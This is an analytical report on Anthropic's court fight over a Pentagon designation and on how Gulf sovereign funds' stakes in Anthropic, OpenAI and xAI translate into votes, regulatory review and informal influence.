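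Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, along with former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

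Morse predicts that the court will grant the pending request, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Counting the loss

When Anthropic announced its funding round in February 2026, it put its annualised revenue at about $14 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it is usually less than a fast-growing company earns over the following year.

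| Item | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon award, if fully spent over its two years | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| Revenue Anthropic feared losing in 2026 | "Multiple billions", so at least $2 billion | At least 14% |

If the Pentagon had only ended this agreement, Anthropic would have lost less than one per cent of its revenue, and probably even less, because $200 million was a ceiling. Anthropic also sold Claude to the department through other companies, so the award understates its defence business. Even so, the loss Anthropic feared from the full set of measures was at least twenty times the most it could have earned from the award in a year.

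The larger figure needs some caution because it comes from an Anthropic declaration in a case where the company had to show harm, although the government offered no evidence against it. It is also a forecast of what would happen if every measure stayed in force, and Lin blocked most of them within a month. Anthropic expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. That range is so wide that the company evidently did not know how these clients would react. By September, Reuters was reporting Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, but the figure in Lin's judgment covers only losses the company expected.

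### Customers and investors

The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, citing reports from April and June that its revenue and valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had restored the company's position. She was right that the growth cannot show how Anthropic would have done under the full ban.

But Anthropic grew even though the section 4713 designation was in force throughout those months, so the company could survive being labelled and shut out of Pentagon work. Reuters also noted that investors were eagerly awaiting its initial public offering, which would be surprising if the designation had ruined its reputation.

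Anthropic may still lose customers because of the September ruling. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation does not require contractors to stop using them in unrelated work. But separating military from civilian uses of one AI tool is a nuisance, and some firms will find it simpler to drop Claude. A narrow legal ban can thus have some of the same effect as the boycott that Lin struck down.

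Lin's judgment records that some investors also raised concerns with Anthropic similar to those of its customers, but not what they wanted the company to do. Others openly supported Anthropic in a brief listed on the D.C. Circuit's docket, which came from a group that included the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network, the American Federation of Teachers and several investment firms. The group called itself "Values-Led Investors", so its support is poor evidence of what Anthropic's largest shareholders thought. An investor who wanted the company to settle would probably have told Amodei privately.

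### What it cost to keep two limits

Anthropic showed that a developer can keep a commitment even when a government threatens it with nearly every measure available. But Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, and a court blocked the harshest measures within four weeks. A company that earned half its revenue from defence would have been in serious trouble well before the first hearing.

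The government also needed Anthropic. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designations, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, which the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using. Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. This demand also gave Anthropic bargaining power that a developer with a mediocre model would not have had. But a company that relies on such power has to keep building models that governments want, which is awkward if it worries about the pace of AI development.

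Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from finding other suppliers, so its direct effect on how the military uses AI may be small. It may have helped indirectly, since OpenAI tightened the surveillance wording in its own contract on 2 March, when the dispute was getting a lot of attention.

Other developers now have a better idea of what could happen if they refuse the Secretary's demands. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept those demands or risk the same designation. Under Lin's judgment, a developer that refuses has some protection against a government-wide ban or a boycott. But unless a higher court reverses the September ruling, the Pentagon can lawfully exclude that developer from all defence work, including work through other contractors, for insisting on a limit that the Pentagon had accepted for two years.

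## Ownership and control: what a sovereign fund's shares allow it to do

The Pentagon did Anthropic a lot of harm without owning any of it. The Abu Dhabi firm MGX owns shares in Anthropic, but no published document gives it a right to choose a director or block a decision at the company. When the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on them, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

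Control here means a legal right to make or block a company's decisions. Influence means being able to change those decisions without such a right. A sovereign fund can own a large part of a frontier AI developer and have only influence, because these companies' shares separate financial stakes from voting rights to an unusual degree.

### What an investor can get for its money

An economic interest is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if somebody buys the company. Voting power is the right to vote on directors and other matters put to shareholders. Shares usually carry both, but a company can sell shares that carry only one.

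A board seat gives the investor's nominee a vote on the company's main decisions, although the nominee owes legal duties to the company. A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. Information rights entitle an investor to accounts, budgets or briefings that the public does not get.

A veto lets an investor block actions listed in a contract. Most vetoes in startup investing protect the investor's money, for example by stopping the company from issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's own. A veto over annual budgets or product launches could affect safety, and an investor with only 1% of the shares could hold one.

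### The known stakes

Developers usually announce who took part in a funding round but not how much each investor paid, so the third column shows the total raised from all investors. The table combines these announcements with Varghese's account of MGX's investments. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* is the source for Qatar's part in Anthropic's largest private round.

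| Investor | Developer | Rounds and dates | Investor's own payment | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Anthropic | An earlier stake; $30bn, February 2026 (co-lead); $65bn, May 2026; public offering, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Ordinary votes on shares bought in the offering; otherwise undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | $6.6bn, October 2024; later rounds up to $122bn, 2026 (co-lead) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
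| MGX | xAI, now SpaceX | $6bn, December 2024; $20bn, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | $13bn, September 2025; $30bn, February 2026; $65bn, May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, now SpaceX | $6bn, December 2024; $20bn, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now SpaceX | $20bn, January 2026 | $3bn | A minority stake, later exchanged for SpaceX shares; otherwise undisclosed |

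Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, published its own figure. Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, also joined xAI's December 2024 round. It is a listed company in which the Public Investment Fund bought a minority stake in 2022, so calling it a state investor would be an exaggeration.

Before MGX invested in Anthropic, a company tied to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had owned roughly 8% of Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The estate sold about two-thirds of that stake in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest later that year for roughly $450 million. The Mubadala-linked company was the largest buyer in the March sale. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi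 buyers on national-security grounds. Anthropic gave up most of its ability to choose its shareholders when it went public, since anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its stock.

MGX's $20 billion gain can be used to roughly estimate its stake in Anthropic. Varghese's figure uses the first day's closing price of $97.17, so the gain alone equals the value of about 206 million shares. Anthropic has around 18 billion shares, judging by the size of one block that its filing puts at about 5% of the company, plus the shares it sold in November. MGX's stake was worth the gain plus whatever it originally paid, so it must own more than 1% of the company. If it paid half the first-day price on average, the stake was worth $40 billion, or a little over 2%.

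### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus the company filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Three have voting rights of some kind but no claim on profits.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
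| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The general vote covers most shareholder matters. It also elects three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' single Class F share is enough to win any general vote, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so their share of the vote is higher than 50.1%.

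Investors have no formal role in choosing the trustees. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a board committee. The four current trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The trust has the right to appoint a majority of the board, but it has not always used that right in full. In early October it had filled only three of its four seats, as a LessWrong writer pointed out (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left a board of six, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break ties.

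According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. This matters a good deal to anyone relying on the trust to protect safety commitments, but it gives a sovereign fund no such power, since a fund can't hold Class E or Class F shares.

Amazon and Google show that a large shareholder can have little or no voting power. By Zinner's figures, they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, all of it Class N. According to Anthropic (2026), seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but no Gulf fund, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale that closed on 20 November.

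Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold part of its stake to a sovereign fund, the fund would get votes that Amazon never had, though those votes would still be part of the same 49.9%.

### A fund with 3% of Class A

Suppose a sovereign fund owns 3% of Anthropic's Class A shares and nothing else. Class A makes up a little under two-thirds of all the stock, so the fund owns about 2% of the company, close to the rough estimate for MGX above. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected when it filed, the stake would cost about $30 billion. This is what it buys in votes:

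| Decision | The fund's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| A general matter, or one of the three directors elected by the general vote | 3% of 49.9%, or about 1.5% |
| The four directors whom the trust elects | None |
| A general matter on which most founders can't agree | About 3% |
| A general matter after Class F ends | About 3% |

The fund's votes can't change the result in the first row, and neither could all Class A votes combined. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders will generally have no effect on an outcome "regardless of how they vote".

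The third row is a partial exception because, if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The fund's 3% then determines 3% of the founders' votes as well as its own. The fund's influence could be somewhat greater if many small shareholders did not vote and the split counted only votes cast.

Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, investors could then win the three general seats, but only slowly, because the board would divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. The trust would still elect the majority. A group of state funds would need a great deal of stock and time to elect even a minority of the board.

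Corporate law gives the fund a few rights that do not depend on the general vote. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, usually requires a separate vote by a class of shareholders before a company changes its charter in a way that harms that class. Shareholders can also ask to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose, and an investor with at least $2 million of its listed stock can sue them for failing to do so. A fund could in theory sue on the grounds that Anthropic was spending too much on safety. It would probably lose, since the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, but the suit would be public and a nuisance to the company.

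### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the company that sells ChatGPT. At the time, the foundation owned about 26% of that company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. Neither Microsoft nor a fund with 3% could have elected a single director.

The foundation therefore has a role like that of Anthropic's trust, but it is more powerful because it appoints the whole board. It is also less separate from the company, since it owns a large economic stake and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. A foreign shareholder has no legal power over either body. It is unclear how much the foundation would resist management on a safety question, since the people it would have to resist are largely its own members. OpenAI has been preparing for a possible listing, which could bring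 new share classes and would probably force it to publish more about its investors' rights.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, has long held most of the company's votes through supervoting shares, which have several votes each. If a founder owned 40% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everybody else owned one-vote shares, the founder would have about 87% of the votes. A fund with 3% of the one-vote shares would have about 0.4% of the votes.

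These numbers are only an illustration. Supervoting power of this kind shrinks as the founder sells shares, while Anthropic's Class F stays at 50.1% even if the founders give away nearly all their stock. SpaceX also has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. A sovereign fund cannot outvote Musk, but if he decides to please one, there is no independent body with the power to choose most of the directors.

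### When the US government reviews a foreign stake

Company charters and government review both limit foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review foreign investments that might threaten national security.

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Its rules define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. They exclude a stake of 10% or less of the votes if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. An investor that buys 4% and plans to push for a different strategy is not passive, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

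In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some investments that fall short of control. These rules apply to businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For such a business there is no minimum percentage. CFIUS can review the investment if it gives the foreign investor any one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
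- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone to one;
- involvement in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

A frontier developer very likely counts as such a business. The rules cover, among others, a company that holds certain kinds of sensitive personal data and tailors its products to agencies with national-security duties. Health details, for example, often appear in chatbot conversations, and all four developers have sold to the Pentagon.

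Most filings are voluntary, but an investor must notify CFIUS if it is buying at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. Some deals involving export-controlled technology also require notice. The committee can clear a deal, negotiate conditions such as keeping the investor away from technical data, or refer the deal to the President, who may block it or order the investor to sell. If nobody notified CFIUS of an investment, it can still open a case years later.

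The fund with 3% of Class A is outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if it is passive and has no other rights. Its 1.5% of the general vote is far below 10%, and buying shares on Nasdaq doesn't entitle it to technical briefings. If Anthropic gave the same fund a board observer seat, CFIUS could review the investment even though the fund's votes hadn't changed. A fund that owned a quarter of the company in Class N shares would have no voting interest, so it might also be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

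Two Gulf investments in chip companies show how the rules are applied. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip startup that Altman had backed. In 2024 G42, one of MGX's founding partners, sought to buy shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. The two companies notified CFIUS, then changed the deal to non-voting shares and argued that it no longer needed a review. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared the deal.

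A state investor can often reduce its legal exposure by giving up voting rights it did not much need. This is a sensible way to keep a foreign government from running an American company, but it does less to address the concern that the company will want to keep its investor happy.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) considers national security and has no mandate to protect a developer's safety framework. It could clear an investment and the company could then weaken its promises to test models, as long as the change did not raise a security concern. Filings are confidential by law, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the committee reviewed a given funding round. The lack of a public announcement doesn't show that the committee approved the investment or that it never reviewed it.

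US policy has become friendlier to Gulf investors. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review track for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that they distance themselves from China and other adversaries.

### The stricter test for classified work

A company that handles classified information must also meet the Pentagon's rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vetted Anthropic, applies these rules when it grants a facility clearance, the approval a company needs for classified work.

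A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts, even if the foreign interest never uses that power. The power can come from shares, a contract or something else. The FOCI test is wider than the CFIUS test in that officials look at the company's whole relationship with foreign interests rather than a single deal.

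On the standard disclosure form, a company must report any foreign holder with 5% or more of any class of its shares. It must also report foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders and foreign income, including whether a single foreign source provides 5% or more of its revenue. After it gets its clearance, it has to report significant changes. A company might therefore have to disclose a loan from a Gulf fund, or a large data-centre contract, even if it did not have to disclose a small shareholding.

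Reaching 5% doesn't disqualify a company. It leads officials to ask what the investor could do, and the remedy depends mainly on the answer.

| The foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shares but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified matters |
| A right to board representation but not control | Security control agreement | Cleared American directors oversee security and keep the investor's director away from secrets |
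| Control, with the owner still taking part in the business | Special security agreement | Similar protections, with extra approval needed for the most sensitive information |
| Control, with the owner stepping back | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares and run the company independently |

In a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps the profits but gives most of its votes to American proxy holders whom the government approves. The owner usually keeps a say only over a few basic matters, such as selling or dissolving the company. People sometimes propose such a proxy board for AI companies with Gulf investors. It would not suit any of the stakes in the table, because these funds appear to have very few votes to transfer.

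The fund with 3% of Class A is below the 5% reporting threshold. If its stake rose to 6%, Anthropic would have to report it, even though 6% of Class A carries only about 3% of the general vote. Officials would probably require a board resolution, or a security control agreement if the fund had a right to a board seat. If the company refused a remedy that officials thought necessary, they could suspend its clearance, which would stop new classified work.

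FOCI rules therefore give a developer with classified contracts a reason to keep its Gulf investors passive. But the rules do little to protect usage policies, because an investor could press a company to sell more widely or launch sooner without access to classified information.

### Rights outside the share register

In a 2025 memo to staff, Amodei defended taking Gulf money as a purely financial investment, and Anthropic's share classes fit that description fairly well. A fund that holds only Class A shares can't dismiss the board, appoint trustees or stop a model's release. It also can't use its votes to make Anthropic rewrite its safety framework, which needs the board's approval.

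Contracts are harder to judge. Before the offering, Anthropic had not published its investors' rights agreement or its voting agreement, and loops suspected that the investors' rights agreement gave extra powers to the one director whom investors elected. Such agreements commonly include information rights, many of which end when a company goes public. OpenAI is still private, so any such rights its investors hold probably remain in force. A leaked side letter that gave MGX an observer or a veto would overturn many of the conclusions drawn from the published shareholdings.

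Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that a list of shareholdings would not show. Google can't vote, but after its November purchase Anthropic could still ask it for another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. Other supplier contracts cover chip deliveries and what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean anyone has used them as pressure. Even so, a state fund that lent money or built data centres could negotiate similar terms, which would give it more influence than its shares.

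Strong founder control protects Anthropic's founders and Musk from hostile shareholders, but it also means that an investor who wants something has only a few people to persuade. Their hope of raising money in the next round can give an investor influence even without votes.

Quarterly filings may soon fill some of the blanks in the table. Large investment managers covered by US rules must list their American-traded shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The first of these reports to include Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. They would show how many shares a fund held on 31 December, but not any private agreement that came with the shares.

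## Influence without votes: future funding, public positions and shared investors

Two months before Qatar's sovereign fund first invested in Anthropic, Amodei warned his staff in a memo that even investors without votes could gain influence. He defended Gulf money as purely financial, but wrote that the prospect of more money in future rounds could give investors "some soft power" and make their requests "a bit harder to resist". *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes the memo at length.

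A company may also avoid publicly offending an investor's government, or adapt its products to suit that government. An investor with stakes in several rivals may want different things from one that backs a single company. Such influence is hard to prove because executives can guess what an investor wants and act on it without being told.

### The next funding round

The leverage of an investor without votes depends on how easily the company could raise the money elsewhere. The best evidence of such influence would be a term sheet that tied an investment to a policy or product, or emails showing that executives changed a decision because a fund was considering the next round. No evidence of this kind is public for any of the developers.

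Amodei's memo is the best evidence available, because he wrote it for staff and it weakened his own case for taking the money. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and worried that the largest sums might be hard to get "without agreeing to some of these other things". Qatar's fund and MGX have both invested repeatedly since he made that forecast, so the situation he described now exists, but no public record shows Anthropic giving way on anything.

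*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince on Monday 2 November 2026 and signed four agreements. That Friday, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) named MGX among the investors in the first $11 billion of a new round. OpenAI had wanted up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has a good reason to keep MGX happy while it still hopes to raise another $19 billion.

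But the deals were not arranged for that round. An Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*) that the partnership began early in the year. OpenAI would probably have wanted the business anyway, since one agreement brings its models to the UAE's government, companies and schools for five years. OpenAI was also raising money for much of 2026, so almost any deal in Abu Dhabi would have fallen close to a funding round.

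Anthropic now depends less on any single fund because, as a listed company, it can sell new shares to the public. Its listing on 19 November was the largest on record, according to AP's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). Even before that, it was able to turn some investors away, as it did with Saudi buyers in 2024. A fund's leverage would be greatest in a downturn, when other investors have lost interest but the company still has to pay for computing. Reuters noted that enthusiasm for AI companies had already cooled in the month before OpenAI's November round.

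### Anthropic on authoritarian governments

If a company stopped criticising a government after that government's fund invested in it, that would be decent evidence of influence, especially if rivals without the investor kept up their criticism. Silence after the investment is not evidence of this kind if the company was never outspoken before it.

For Anthropic, the dividing line is September 2025, when it received Qatari investment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described this as Anthropic becoming open to a kind of capital it had previously ignored. For OpenAI, the line is October 2024, when MGX joined its funding round.

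| Subject | Before the investment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on authoritarian AI | Democracies should set the terms | The same, with the focus on China |
| Anthropic on chip exports | Backed caps that covered the Gulf | Wants tighter controls aimed at China |
| Anthropic on Gulf governments | Worries in a private memo | A general warning about undemocratic countries with large data centres |
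| OpenAI on authoritarian AI | Called for a democratic coalition | Promotes "democratic AI" |
| OpenAI on Gulf governments | Already seeking money there | Praises the UAE |

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. In April 2025 Anthropic publicly supported a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, including the Gulf. Anthropic's sharpest words about the region were in the July memo, which Amodei did not write for publication. In it he described a "race to the bottom" among AI companies getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East".

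After Qatar invested, Amodei published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. It listed undemocratic countries that host large data centres as a risk, though a smaller one than China. MGX co-led Anthropic's funding round the next month.

Anthropic's fullest statement since then is *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because AI could let a regime carry out surveillance and repression with fewer people.

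The paper does not mention the Gulf states. It concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party as "the regime that is most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism".

In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a double standard for warning about authoritarian AI while Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of the company. He conceded that the stake was probably small. Anthropic declined to comment.

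The paper's reason for singling out China is a good one, since no Gulf state has a developer close to the frontier. Focusing on China would have made sense even if Anthropic had never dealt with Gulf investors. Some of the paper's advice could also cost the Gulf money. Anthropic wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. Its example is Southeast Asia, but such a rule would probably burden data centres in Abu Dhabi too.

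Biddle's criticism is stronger on the paper's last recommendation, which urges Washington to promote exports of American AI. A government can use an imported model for surveillance just as it can use a domestic one. Anthropic says it is concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems" with access to frontier AI, so the paper should have explained which governments should not get these exports. Doing so would have been awkward for Anthropic, which has shareholders in Abu Dhabi and Doha and is trying to repair relations with an administration that promotes the exports. The paper repeatedly praises that administration's policies.

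On the whole, Anthropic does not seem to have gone silent. It has remained outspoken about China, and it said little in public about Gulf governments before they invested. The end of its campaign for export caps looks more suspicious, but the Trump administration had scrapped the rule in May 2025, four months before Qatar invested. The investments may still have kept Anthropic from becoming more critical of the Gulf as the region's data centres grew. Drafts of the May paper might settle this, particularly if someone deleted a passage on the Gulf.

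### OpenAI and "democratic AI"

OpenAI's message about authoritarian governments has hardly changed since MGX invested. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, Altman called for an American-led coalition to keep authoritarian states from dominating AI. OpenAI (2025) promised an alternative to authoritarian AI when it launched a programme for foreign governments in May 2025. The programme's security principles included keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, which an Abu Dhabi investor would not have requested.

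However, the term "democratic AI" is loosely defined. OpenAI's examples were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". None of these requires elections, so OpenAI could offer democratic AI to a monarchy. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that people in the United States and abroad disagree widely about what the phrase means.

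At the November 2026 signing, Altman said that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were "setting a bold, global standard for AI integration". Abu Dhabi is a customer as well as an investor, and chief executives generally flatter large customers, so the remark does not show which relationship mattered. There is also no clean baseline from before the investment, because a company that hopes for an investment may be careful about what it says long before it gets one. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Altman had been going to the UAE to raise money since 2023.

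### Uber and the murder of Jamal Khashoggi

Uber's chief executive is one of the few who have had to speak publicly about a killing by an investor's government. Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a *Washington Post* columnist, in 2018. When Uber's chief executive discussed the murder in an interview, the Saudi Public Investment Fund held about $1.9 billion of Uber's stock, the fifth-largest stake in the company, according to Fortune (2019), and the fund's head sat on Uber's board.

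In November 2019 an interviewer asked Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, whether the fund's head should stay on the board. The Week's *Uber CEO compares Jamal Khashoggi's murder to his company's own 'mistakes'* quotes his reply that the Saudi government "said that they made a mistake" and that people who make mistakes can be forgiven. He compared Khashoggi's murder to an accident in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman.

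He soon retracted his answer in a follow-up statement, calling the killing "reprehensible" and saying, "I said something in the moment that I don’t believe" (Los Angeles Times, *Uber CEO calls journalist Jamal Khashoggi’s murder a ‘mistake,’ then backtracks*, 2019). He also apologised to his staff two days after the broadcast (Digital Trends, *Uber CEO apologizes for calling murder of Saudi journalist Khashoggi a ‘mistake’*).

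Fortune reported that critics thought he was placating a big investor. They seem at least partly right, because it is hard to imagine him being so forgiving of a government with no stake in Uber. But nobody has shown that the fund asked him to say it, and he may just have been clumsily defending a fellow director. The Saudi fund also had a seat on Uber's board, whereas MGX has no known board seat at a frontier developer.

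The retraction shows that public anger can outweigh an investor's feelings. That is only partly reassuring, because people noticed what Khosrowshahi said. They would have had much less to be angry about if he had turned down the interview, and the same is true when an AI company leaves a paragraph out of a policy paper.

### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE

In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's dialect, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's answers would be consistent with the monarchy's political line. The details were not final, and ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global version, with content removed where Emirati law required it.

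OpenAI can adjust its existing model's behaviour for this with further training, which costs far less than training a new model. The result is less predictable than an ordinary software filter, and users may find ways around the restrictions.

OpenAI set out its own limits the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). In every deployment, it will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation. These "red-line principles" were already in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how models should behave. Other promises cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. Localising those products "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", and the chatbot must tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons.

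A version built for a government may not count as a consumer product. If an Emirati official asked it about a jailed dissident, a model following the consumer rules could decline and explain that the law requires this. A model trained to follow the government's line might instead present the official account of the case as fact, and the official would have no way to tell. OpenAI's red line against manipulation might forbid this, but the company has not explained how it would apply that rule to a government's internal chatbot.

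To confirm that the version crosses these limits, someone would have to ask it and the global ChatGPT the same political questions, in Arabic and English, and compare the answers. No such comparison is public. The deals of November 2026 are better documented but less political. In the first pilot, on food imports, models help officials check applications against the rules, and officials make the final decisions. Stanciuc mentions no restrictions on political content.

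Even a clear breach would not show that MGX's shares had caused it, because access to a market is usually enough reason for a company to adapt its product. OpenAI has also adapted ChatGPT for students in Estonia, without any known Estonian stake in the company. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long censored material to operate in some countries.

Abu Dhabi differs from an ordinary market in that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42, OpenAI's partner on the local version of its chatbot, and MGX, which invests in OpenAI. If OpenAI refused a request about the chatbot, the person who oversees Abu Dhabi's next investment in the company could learn of it. Correspondence that mentioned the chatbot and the funding together would be good evidence of influence, but none is public.

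### One fund in rival developers

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) concluded that the UAE had more invested in the AI race through private markets than any other Gulf state, because MGX held stakes in three rival developers.

An investor like MGX has less reason than most to care which developer wins. Suppose a fund owns 2% of each of two rivals, and one takes business worth $1 billion in profit from the other. The fund gains $20 million on one stake and loses $20 million on the other. But if a price war costs the two companies $1 billion in combined profit, the fund loses $20 million, so it would prefer them to compete less fiercely.

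That might be good for safety, since developers often blame competition when they weaken a commitment. A fund with stakes in all of them would also suffer if one company's accident led governments to restrict the whole industry. According to Varghese, MGX said its money for Anthropic would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". MGX gave up nothing by saying this, and it also owns data centres, which earn more when people use more AI.

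The worry is that the fund could pass one developer's secrets to another, or encourage rivals to take the same position on a government policy. Evidence of this would be briefing papers with unpublished details of a competitor's models, or similar messages from the fund to several companies. The public evidence is much weaker. At a meeting in October 2026, MGX's directors reviewed several of its AI investments and noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that one board considers the rivals together, but shareholders normally look at revenue, and Anthropic published its own figures that month when it filed to go public.

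MGX's range of investments also gives it more leverage in funding rounds. If one developer disappoints it, MGX can put new money into a competitor it already knows well.

### Sovereign funds in other industries

Economists have mostly studied sovereign funds by measuring the "abnormal return", which is how much a company's share price moves when a fund's purchase becomes public, beyond what the wider market would predict. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) and Kotter and Lel (2011) both found that shares rise on the news. *A Financial Force to be Reckoned With?*, a review of such studies, puts the rise at 1 to 3%, compared with about 5% when similar private investors buy.

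The two early studies led to more favourable conclusions than later work supports. Dewenter and colleagues concluded that the funds tend to be active owners, which could help a company if they monitor its managers. Kotter and Lel thought the market reacted to the funds much as it did to other large investors.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) tested this with a larger sample and a better comparison, using 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 and 5,975 by private financial investors. Shares rose by an average of 0.84% after a sovereign fund's purchase and 4.82% after a private one. Much of the gap arose because the funds chose different companies and bought smaller stakes. Adjusting for these differences left a discount of 1.31 percentage points, worth more than $60 million for the average purchase. Over the next three years,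 profitability and sales growth at the sovereign funds' companies also worsened relative to companies that private investors had bought into.

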